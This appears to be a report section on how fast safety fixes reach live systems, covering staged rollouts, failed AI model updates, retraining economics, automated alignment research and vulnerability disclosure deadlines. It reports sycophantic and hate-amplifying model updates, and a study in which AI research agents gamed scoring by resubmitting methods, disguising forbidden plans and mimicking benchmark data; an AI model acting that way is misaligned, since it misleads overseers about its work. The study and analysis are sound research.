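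CrowdStrike describes the file as part of its regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so it was not an urgent fix. The company released its software in stages but sent these files to everyone at once. Even customers who had chosen to stay a version or two behind got the file if their version was recent enough to use it. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of machines first, it would have crashed about 80,000 at most. Watching those machines for ten minutes before sending the file to the rest would have delayed some data collection by that long.

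The Cloudflare outage is a better example of harm from urgency. The company screens traffic for many websites, and that week it was protecting customers from a serious new flaw in React, the website framework. It had already released rules to block the attack, according to TechInformed (2025). Engineers then began gradually increasing how much of each request the system inspects. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

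That second change caused the outage. Engineers had used the same off switch many times, but never on this type of rule, and using it there triggered a bug that had been in the code for years (Cloudflare, 2025). Automatic alerts went off three minutes after the change. The engineers reversed it 21 minutes later, and all traffic was back to normal a minute after that.

Releasing the change to 1% of servers first would almost certainly have caught the fault, and the errors would have affected about 0.3% of traffic instead of 28%. Customers would have kept their existing protection, which did not depend on the testing tool, though the wider inspection might have reached some of them a little later. After an outage on 18 November, which also followed a change made for security reasons, Cloudflare had already decided to review the system that skips stages. That outage lasted about two hours and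 ten minutes, according to the company's later plan for preventing such failures (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had not finished the new safeguards when the December outage began.

### Model updates that passed their tests

The three AI cases show how bad behaviour escapes testing, but they can't be used to estimate how often safety fixes fail, because the developers gave no urgent reason for these updates.

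Users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a longer or larger trial with the same measures would only have made the company more confident. OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all would have used this model.

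Those users would have lost little if OpenAI had waited, since the old version was good enough to restore. The only urgent safety fix in the episode was the system prompt change on Sunday night. It seems to have worked, although OpenAI published no measurements of its effect.

The faulty Grok update went live at about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025. One of the obsolete instructions it added was to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok amplified hate speech when a thread contained it. Staff noticed the next morning and switched the bot off at 3.13pm, according to the copy of xAI's statement reproduced on *groks instructies*. Grok therefore kept posting for at least three hours after they noticed the problem.

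xAI says that it normally tests changes to the bot before releasing them, and that its tests include the system prompt. It didn't explain how this change got through. Comparing the complete prompt before and after the update would have revealed the extra lines without any live users. A small first stage would probably have worked too, if xAI had measured hateful replies in it. Engadget reports that Grok praised Hitler and sometimes did so unprompted, which an automatic grader should recognise.

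The faults in Anthropic's systems in August 2025 were much harder to detect. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, and many misdirected requests still got a reasonable answer. Later messages in an affected conversation tended to go to the same wrong servers, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic had released its changes to small groups first, but its evaluations didn't detect the problem.

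Suppose graders flag 2% of normal answers as poor, and one in ten misdirected requests adds another poor answer. The share of flagged answers would then rise from 2% to 2.08%. Anthropic would need to grade about 386,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, with the same false-alarm limit as before. A benchmark of a few thousand questions would almost never reveal it.

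Another, more obvious fault began on 25 August, when stray Thai or Chinese characters started appearing in some answers to English questions. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that caused it. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. If that test had already been in place, a brief first stage of the rollout might have stopped the fault on the first day.

The last of the three faults came from a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers released what they thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model's code for its chips. The bug sometimes produced completely wrong results, but it came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools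 were switched on. After users complained, Anthropic undid the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

The workaround had been in place for eight months, so nobody needed the repair that week. Anthropic could have run the new code beside the old for as long as it liked, though it might still have missed the bug, because the same request could fail once and succeed the next time. Anthropic closed the case on 17 September, 43 days after the routing fault began, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

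### The record that would give a failure rate

Unlike most post-mortems, OpenAI's account includes the number of updates that didn't fail. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o and withdrawn one of them for sycophancy. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 70%, and all five updates were routine.

To work out how often urgent fixes do harm, developers would have to publish a record of every update, including the successful ones. For each, it would need to state:

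- the date, the part of the system changed and the reason
- whether the developer treated it as urgent, and which tests it shortened or skipped
- the size and length of each release stage
- whether the developer later revised it or rolled it back, and when staff first noticed the fault
- how many people the fault affected, including people who received wrongful refusals
- how long users went without the fix while tests were running.

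The last item matters because a developer could get a very low failure rate by delaying every fix for months. The developer should also wait before counting an update as a success. Anthropic began to investigate its routing fault only after three weeks, and some of the patches in the 2002 data were not found to be faulty until more than a year after release. A check at 90 days, corrected if more faults emerge later, would miss few of the faults that people ever notice.

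Parts of this record already exist. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to describe their known limitations. Anthropic's log gives the dates of incidents, but not of changes that caused no problems.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its updates fail, a single developer would need 59 updates in a row without a failure, which would take about 12 years at the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Developers change prompts and filters more often, so they would learn the failure rates for those changes sooner, but they should report them separately because an edit to a prompt is much easier to undo than new weights. Comparing urgent updates with routine ones takes even more data. If 10% of urgent updates and 5% of routine ones failed, researchers would need about 340 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.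 Several developers would probably have to agree on what counts as a failure and then pool their records.

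## When retraining pays and how quickly it can be done

Retraining is usually the slowest and most expensive way to update a live AI system, so an operator should first work out whether it is worth doing. This is easiest to judge when a model has gone stale, because its errors are frequent enough to count and nobody is trying to cause them.

### How operators decide that a model is stale

A model goes stale through drift, a change in the data it handles. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) distinguishes two main types. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, as when a fraud detector trained on shop purchases starts to receive mostly online ones. Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input, as when a new version of a programming library changes the correct answer to a coding question.

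The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter. Staff can plan for it, but the operator pays for retraining even when little has changed, and may have to wait months to respond to a large change. An alternative is a drift trigger, software that compares recent inputs or error rates with earlier ones and starts retraining when the difference is too large to be chance. But its decision is not based on what retraining costs or how much it would help.

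Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe an estate agency whose model predicts house prices. If studio flats have become more expensive but the agency's customers ask only about mansions, retraining will hardly improve the answers they get. Their cost-aware method, CARA, therefore weights the old model's errors on recent examples by how closely those examples resemble users' current questions. It then subtracts the same measure for the model's training data, so that questions that were always hard don't trigger retraining.

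CARA then compares this staleness with the cost of retraining, which the operator has to express in the same units, for instance by treating five seconds of training as equal to 150 wrong predictions. One version of CARA retrains when current staleness passes a threshold, another when accumulated staleness does, and a third at the fixed interval that would have had the lowest cost in the past. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report that, on real data, CARA gave better accuracy than drift detectors with fewer retrainings.

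### Adding up the two costs

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, count the cost of every prediction error over a set number of periods, plus a charge for each retraining. The operator wants the schedule that minimises

total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of average losses in each period)

Here N is the number of predictions in a period and e is the cost of an error. If each prediction is either right or wrong, the average loss is the model's error rate. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN, the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong.

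Suppose a model makes 100,000 predictions a month, each error costs 10 and retraining costs 50,000. Then α is 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.05. Retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point for five months. Now suppose that each month of age adds 0.2 points to the error rate, which costs 2,000 a month. With the retrainings spaced as well as possible, the extra costs over a year are:

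| Retrainings | Cost of staleness | Cost of retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156,000 | 0 | 156,000 |
| 1 | 72,000 | 50,000 | 122,000 |
| 2 | 44,000 | 100,000 | 144,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 180,000 |
| 12 | 0 | 600,000 | 600,000 |

One retraining, in the sixth or seventh month, is cheapest. A quarterly schedule would cost more than never retraining at all.

Operators don't know how fast a model will go stale, so Regol and colleagues forecast it. Their method fits a simple linear regression to past results. It predicts a range for a model's loss from when the model was trained, when it will be used, the gap between the two and how much the inputs have shifted recently. The method then adds up the possible costs of retraining now and of keeping the old model, and retrains only if the total cost in a bad outcome, set at the 95th percentile, is lower with retraining than without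 it. This cautious rule gave lower costs than comparing the middle of each range on five of the six datasets where the researchers tried both.

They tested the method on five real datasets (electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, computer game reviews and wildlife photographs) and two artificial ones. It had the lowest cost, averaged over a range of values of α, on six of the seven. The exception was flight delays, where CARA's cost was about half a percent lower, although the paper's abstract claims a consistent win on all seven. The method's advantage over the next best was 18% on the wildlife photographs, 8% on one artificial dataset, 5% on electricity prices and under 1% on the other three.

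The electricity data show that a drift trigger can ignore the cost of retraining. The ADWIN detector retrained about once in eight periods whether retraining was cheap or expensive. Someone with perfect foresight would have retrained five or six times when it was cheap and never when it was expensive. The new method averaged 2.5 retrainings when it was cheap and 0.1 when it was expensive, so it responded to cost but still retrained too rarely when retraining was cheap.

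None of these experiments used a language model. Most used small decision-tree models that sort things into two classes, and the method had about 21 past measurements to learn from. A developer of large models may have fewer, and each new model may differ from the last in much more than how recent its training data is.

### How many retrainings can pay

Regol and colleagues also offer a quick check on whether retraining is worth considering. Let T be the number of periods, and let L be the most that the loss in any one period can differ between two models trained one period apart. Their limit on r*, the best number of retrainings, is

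r* ≤ T − √(α ÷ L)

In the example above, α is 0.05 and L is 0.002, so α ÷ L is 25 and its square root is 5. Over 12 months the formula allows at most 12 − 5 = 7 retrainings. If α ÷ L is above 121, its square root is more than 11 and the formula allows none.

The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't quite support this. It shows that going from r retrainings to r + 1 can lower the total loss by at most L(T − r)². The extra retraining can't be worthwhile once that figure is no higher than α, which happens when r is at least T − √(α ÷ L). The proof's last line reverses this inequality. The argument supports rounding the formula's answer up to a whole number, whereas the paper in effect rounds it down. Both give seven when α ÷ L is 25. Just above 121, however, rounding up gives a limit of one retraining, and the limit reaches zero only at 144.

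Rounding down gives a wrong answer if retraining is very cheap. Suppose α is a quarter of L and each period of age adds L to the loss. The formula allows 11 retrainings in 12 periods. But skipping one retraining saves only a quarter of L and adds at least L to the loss, so the operator should retrain all 12 times.

For expensive retraining, a direct count gives a much tighter limit. A model that is six periods fresher can save at most 6L in each period. If the operator retrains in the sixth of 12 periods, the new model serves for seven of them and saves at most 42L. Retraining in the seventh period gives the same limit, and every other date gives a lower one. So no retraining can pay if α ÷ L is above 42. If the ratio is 25, one retraining may pay but two can't, because the operator could always drop one of the two, saving 25L and adding at most 21L to the loss. This agrees with the table,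 where one retraining was best.

An operator can use the count before building any forecasting system. In the example, 42L is 84,000, so retraining can't pay for itself within the year if it costs more than that. It could still do so over a longer period, since a new model may remain useful after December.

### What changes when retraining is a safety fix

A rare but dangerous answer barely affects the average loss. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the model's 100,000 monthly answers is dangerous, and retraining would halve that, preventing five dangerous answers a month. At the ordinary cost of 10 per error, this saves 50 a month, which doesn't justify spending 50,000 on retraining. But if each dangerous answer does 20,000 worth of harm, retraining saves 100,000 a month and pays for itself in about two weeks.

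The same formula works for both cases as long as the operator weights severe errors separately. Forecasting severe errors is harder, because if nobody has recorded a dangerous answer in the past seven periods, a regression will predict none in the eighth. The operator has to look for such answers by testing the model with difficult prompts or replaying stored conversations.

Attackers also respond to the fix, whereas house prices don't change because an estate agency has retrained its model. Suppose retraining initially stops 100 dangerous answers a day. Over 90 days it would prevent 9,000 if attackers carried on as before, but only about 1,440 if they found new jailbreaks fast enough to halve its effect every ten days. A slow repair may therefore be worth much less than the developer expected at the start, which is one reason to use a safety filter as a stopgap.

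Training a model to behave better in one way can make it worse in another. Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a remedy for sycophancy and jailbreaks, teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing flattery or an attack as it would if the prompt didn't contain them. Africa and Mani (2026), cited in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), found that this can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. That makes sense, since consistency only helps if the model's usual response is good.

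In one study, 28 safety researchers proposed ways to fix seven kinds of bad behaviour in small models. For three of the seven, no proposal improved the model on every safety benchmark without failing a check on its general abilities. In another experiment in that study, AI agents had to find more original methods than usual. On the benchmarks that guided the search, their fix for sycophancy did at least as well as the one found without this requirement, but it did worse in a separate audit using simulated conversations. A developer that looked only at the benchmarks would have had no reason to choose the fix that did better in the audit.

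### Letting AI agents search for the fix

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether AI agents could do this kind of repair. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, invented facts and leaks of private information. For each, they picked a small open-weight model that showed it.

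Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and shared the result with the other four. This went on for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

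The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

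The best-scoring methods improved all ten models on another benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in the simulated conversations they reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case. A fix based on a single benchmark did not work as broadly, so training against only one reported jailbreak may not protect a model against others.

In experiments where the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the complete version closed only 23–29% of the gap for sycophancy.

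The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' use of Opus 4.8 cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

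An experiment on a much larger model is more relevant to a live service. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve all ten behaviours at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the ten behaviours, made the model more aware of being tested or made it refuse more harmless requests. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

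The 65% figure probably overstates the result a little, because the same kind of audit guided the search and supplied the final score. Sonnet 5 is almost as capable as the model it was repairing, by the index the researchers used, so the result is weak evidence about repairing a much stronger model. They did not test whether the improvements would last through heavy training on other tasks, so a developer that repairs a model and then trains it further as a coding agent would have to check it again.

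The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the confirmed attempts became the reported solution for a failure, but the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

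*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated researchers could make systematic errors even if they were honest. Much safety work involves vague tasks that are hard to check, so the researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident in the model. Chen and colleagues avoided the worst of this by choosing failures with good benchmarks. Their method is therefore best suited to a developer that needs to repair a well-understood fault quickly, and it can't help with a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

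### From a complaint to a repaired model

Even if agents can find a fix in 60 hours, users will wait longer for it, because the developer has to reproduce the behaviour before the search, then test the new weights and release them in stages after it. If reproducing the behaviour takes seven days, testing takes 14 and the release takes two, and people need 28 days to find a training method, the whole repair takes 51 days. Cutting the search to 60 hours reduces that to about 26 days, most of which is testing.

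The clearest published dates are for filters. Anthropic took 59 days to replace Fable 5's broad biology filter, and at most 18 days to train the filter that ended the model's suspension. For main models, developers' accounts omit the retraining time, which would be the most useful number. OpenAI, for example, did not publish how long it took to retrain the internal model it paused in 2026. It could repair GPT-4o quickly because it only had to restore the old weights.

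The routine release cycle gives a rough idea of how long less urgent fixes take. GPT-4o received a major update about every ten weeks, so the fix for a fault reported just after an update would take about ten weeks to arrive, or 20 if it missed the next release.

### Fixes that arrive only in a newer model

A developer may fix a problem in its next model and leave the current one unchanged. In August 2026 TechCrunch tested several versions of Claude Opus and found that Opus 4.6 still produced sexual content that Anthropic's rules prohibit, while later versions resisted the reported jailbreak. Only people who moved to a later version got the improvement.

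Opus 4.6 was still available as a legacy model on 7 November, according to a personal website about AI models (Dubach, 2026). Anthropic gave 5 February 2027 as the earliest possible retirement date. Unless the company adds a filter or repairs the weights before then, the fault will remain in the live system for more than five months after TechCrunch's tests.

Opus 4.6 costs more than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic now recommends for most work. Dubach lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. Some customers still have good reason to keep the older model, because a newer one behaves differently in thousands of small ways. A company that has spent months checking Opus 4.6's summaries of insurance claims would have to check the new model's summaries too, and it may never have had a user who wanted sexual content. Researchers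 also need old models to repeat earlier experiments. Retraining Opus 4.6 under the same name would not satisfy either group, because it would replace the model they had tested.

The argument against keeping old versions available is that an attacker can choose among them. If a provider offers five models and four resist a jailbreak, anyone who wants the prohibited answer will use the fifth. How much this matters depends on what the old model can do. Written pornography is easy to find elsewhere, so withdrawing Opus 4.6 for everyone would prevent little harm unless children were using it. Withdrawing an old model that gave effective help with a weapon could prevent serious harm. Older models are usually less capable, which limits the danger, but a provider should check whether this holds for each serious fault.

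Instead of withdrawing the old model or leaving it alone, a provider could put an up-to-date filter in front of it, or close it to new accounts and keep it only for business customers that need it. Both options would keep the tested model available while reducing the number of people who could misuse it.

### Approving retraining in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, this could mean a review for every important retraining, while hospitals keep using the outdated version.

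In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. A plan has three parts. The first lists the changes the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks. If the maker follows the plan, it can release those updates without a new submission. Changes outside the plan may need one, and the plan can't be used to give the device a new medical purpose.

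A hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might have a plan that allows retraining each quarter on images from new scanner models. The maker could release the update if it still found at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a reserved set of images and raised no more false alarms than before. If the update failed either test, hospitals would stay on the old version. Because the plan sets the threshold in advance, nobody would have to argue about it after seeing the results, when the maker has already paid for the training and wants to release the update.

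AI developers could write similar plans for safety retraining without waiting for a regulator. They can decide beforehand which behaviours they will test for side effects, how many extra refusals they will accept and who can approve a release, even though they can't predict next year's jailbreaks. Such a plan would suit a fault like the one in Opus 4.6, because the developer already has newer models that resist the attack and can measure how far a repaired version falls short of them.

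## How long a flaw should stay secret

A developer still testing a fix has good reason to keep the flaw secret, because fewer attackers will know to use it. But outsiders find many flaws, so the developer rarely controls the secret alone. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and they publish the details afterwards. When several organisations have to prepare fixes, they may agree to an embargo, under which none of them will reveal the flaw before a set date.

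Secrecy gives the vendor time to fix a flaw but removes the pressure to act. Researchers at Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, had spent over a decade letting vendors choose when flaws were made public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team now sets a deadline and publishes the details when it expires. It reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

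Project Zero chose those two examples itself, but wider evidence supports the same conclusion. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public, and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

### Project Zero's changing deadline

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, but it has changed when it publishes flaws that are fixed early. In a 2020 trial that Willis (2020) calls "Full 90", the team published every flaw on day 90, so that vendors that finished sooner would give their users more time to install the patch. According to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, vendors did not speed up much and still worried that details would appear before most users had patched. The team therefore introduced the "90+30"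 rule, under which it waited 30 days after a patch before publishing (Willis (2021)).

On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days and returned to a fixed date. The deadline is still 90 days but falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table compares the new rule with Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| Patch ready | Details public under 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
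|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

For now, if a vendor patches a flaw quickly, the flaw stays secret for longer than it would have under the old rule. The new policy becomes much stricter only when the deadline shortens.

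Project Zero also ended its 14-day grace period for vendors that had almost finished a fix. Of the 1,927 flaws in its records from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Without the grace period, 298 flaws, or 15%, would have become public before they were fixed. Some vendors probably used the extra two weeks because they were available, so the number might have been lower.

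The 90-day deadline still has a few exceptions. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that flaws already under attack follow a separate Google policy, which has set a seven-day deadline. Hardware flaws may get more time. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, stayed secret for 216 days.

### A model of the best deadline

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that then decides when to release the patch. Attackers may discover the flaw during the secret period, and publication makes attacks more likely. The vendor saves money by working more slowly and bears only part of its customers' losses, so, left alone, it usually releases the patch later than would be best for society. The public body should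 therefore shorten the secret period to make the vendor release the patch sooner.

A simplified version with assumed costs shows how this works, and how a deadline can be too short. Suppose that finishing a patch in t days costs 3,600,000 ÷ t, because a rushed job takes more engineers away from other work. While the flaw is secret, customers lose an expected 1,000 a day to attackers who find it independently. The total cost is

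3,600,000 ÷ t + 1,000 × t

which is lowest at 60 days. If the vendor bears only a quarter of customers' losses, its own cost is lowest at 120 days.

Now suppose that losses rise to 10,000 a day once the flaw is public. With a 60-day deadline, taking one more day would save the vendor about 1,000, but its share of that day's losses would be 2,500, so it releases the patch on time. With a 30-day deadline, an extra day initially saves it 4,000, so it misses the deadline and finishes on about day 38. For those eight days, the flaw is public and has no patch. The total cost is about 204,000, compared with 120,000 under the 60-day deadline and 150,000 with no deadline.

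AI could change both the losses from keeping a flaw secret and the cost of patching it. If it made secret flaws four times as easy for attackers to find, losses during the secret period would rise to 4,000 a day, and the best release date would move from day 60 to day 30. The vendor would still miss a 30-day deadline by eight days, because the patch would cost as much to prepare as before. If AI also halved that cost, the vendor would meet the deadline. A 30-day rule therefore makes more sense if AI helps vendors write and test patches as well as helping attackers find flaws.

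In the example, losses stop when the vendor releases the patch, but many users take weeks to install it. The example also leaves out the quality of the patch. Arora, Telang and Xu add this in an extension of their model and find that a longer secret period doesn't always produce a better patch. In another extension, some users can protect themselves with a workaround once they know about the flaw, which is a reason to publish sooner.

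### Evidence that secrets last less long

Himanshu Anand, the Cloudflare analyst who built an exploit from a React patch in 30 minutes, thinks the 90-day deadline is obsolete. The Decoder lists four assumptions that he says no longer hold:

- the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it
- anyone else who finds it will take their time
- the vendor has a head start in preparing a patch
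- attackers need days or weeks to turn that patch into an exploit.

Anand's evidence against the first two is a flaw he reported in April 2026, which let people take goods from an online store without paying. The store told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others had found it and kept quiet.

Ten rediscoveries in six weeks is about one every four days. At that rate, if one finder in 100 were a criminal, the chance that a criminal had the flaw would be about 7% after 30 days and 19% after 90. But Anand presumably chose this case because it was striking, and a payment flaw on a public website may be much easier to find than a subtle mistake in an operating system. The store could also have repaired its own servers without waiting for users to install anything, but it had not done so when he wrote about the case, so secrecy mostly protected a slow vendor.

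Anand cites the Linux flaw Dirty Frag as evidence against the third assumption. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, reported it to the Linux kernel's security team on 29 and 30 April. On 7 May he agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, so that they could prepare patches together. Someone else published details within hours. Kim then released his full account after consulting the distributors, none of which had a patch ready. Some administrators had blocked Copy Fail, a flaw published a week earlier, by switching off the feature it used, but this did not protect them from Dirty Frag.

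The Decoder describes the people who broke the embargo as independent discoverers. But Kim had also submitted patches publicly, and Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security fix. An attentive reader may therefore have been able to work out the flaw from the patches during the embargo. If so, the remedy is to develop security patches in private, and a shorter embargo alone would have helped little.

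A vague hint may now be enough to find a secret flaw with AI. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. He found that his AI agents could locate a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about, and that he could have exploited it well before the public patch. Willison concludes that open-source projects need new ways of handling embargoes.

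This finding may weaken the case for another of Project Zero's policies. Software often passes from one company to another before it reaches users, so a phone maker may need to install a chip maker's patch. To help such companies prepare, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team says publicly that it has done so. The team had argued that naming a product gives attackers little useful information, since all complex software has flaws. That argument is less convincing if an AI agent can search the whole product cheaply. But Madhavapeddy is an expert describing his own success, and measuring how much a hint helps would require trials with many hints, including those that led nowhere.

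Attacks can start while maintainers are still preparing a release, as with the PHP flaws of October 2026. One researcher using AI found the flaws in a week, after they had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. According to The Costa Rica News, a cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch came out. On 27 October, the extent of successful attacks was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

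The attacker could have found the PHP flaws independently, heard about them from someone involved, or noticed an early code change. Shorter deadlines mainly reduce the risk of independent discovery. Telling fewer people reduces leaks but can leave some distributors without a patch on the day of publication.

These cases are also a biased sample, because an embargo that holds for five days rarely makes the news. Project Zero and other groups that find many flaws could provide better evidence by publishing how often someone else reported or exploited one of those flaws while it was still secret, and how many days into the embargo that happened.

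### The argument over 30 days

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives Project Zero's reasons for the new policy. Attackers find flaws sooner and can learn about a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the 30 days for installing patches created a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

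Anthropic is making a similar change for flaws that its Claude models find in other organisations' software. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, down from 90 days. A vendor that is making progress may get 14 more days. Flaws under attack have a seven-day deadline, which Anthropic may extend by seven more days. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

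The two organisations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero says severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. But the expected harm from another day of secrecy depends on both, so the cost model supports Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe flaws. Project Zero uses one deadline partly because it reports only flaws it considers serious and wants to avoid arguing about each rating.

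Vendors told Project Zero that switching immediately to a 30-day disclosure deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that they might end up fixing flaws reported by Project Zero before more dangerous ones reported by other researchers, and that vendors that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by delaying the 30-day rule until 2028. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of Qualys called the vendors' objection fair but said the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline".

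Another objection is that hurried vendors will release worse patches. An engineer with three weeks left may block the reported attack without looking for variations of it. The SharePoint case shows that a longer deadline doesn't prevent this, since Microsoft's first patch failed after almost two months of work. But the 30-day limit would affect many repairs, because developers needed more than 30 days to fix a third of the flaws in the five open-source programs that Huang and colleagues studied.

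Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, may also have more reports than they can handle. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will burn out and give up. The article also reports that over 100,000 flaws had been discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

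By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the other 88% aren't necessarily failures to patch in time. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be mistaken. Even so, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, almost six times the number of flaws with known patches.

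A deadline can make a vendor work harder, but it can't help a team that is already working at full capacity. Suppose a project receives eight valid reports a week and can fix five. If the pace never changes, the other three will eventually go public without a patch, and a 30-day deadline only means this happens sooner than with a 90-day one. The project needs fewer low-value reports, more engineers or patches it can use with little extra work. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers and send a suggested patch where it can, which addresses part of the problem.

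Users may not keep up either. Verizon puts the median time organisations take to finish patching at 43 days. To give them that long before the details are published, a vendor would have to release its patch by day 47 under a 90-day deadline and by day 17 under a 60-day one, and could not do so under a 30-day deadline. This matters less if attackers can already work out the flaw from the patch. Keeping the details secret then does little for slow users, while publishing them helps defenders test the repair and write temporary blocks.

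Publishing the details of a flaw is more dangerous when it has no patch. Project Zero used to defend its disclosure deadlines by arguing that this made little difference, because attackers still needed a lot of work to turn a report into a practical attack. AI weakens that argument because it reduces this work as well as the value of secrecy. The flaws Project Zero reports are often only one part of a complete attack, so publication doesn't always give attackers everything they need. But a vendor should have an interim block ready before the deadline, even if the patch is late.

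### When the flaw is in an AI system

The provider of a hosted AI service can repair a software flaw on its own servers before telling anyone. Users have nothing to install, so they don't need an extra 30 days after the repair. They may still need to know what happened, especially if someone could have read their data.

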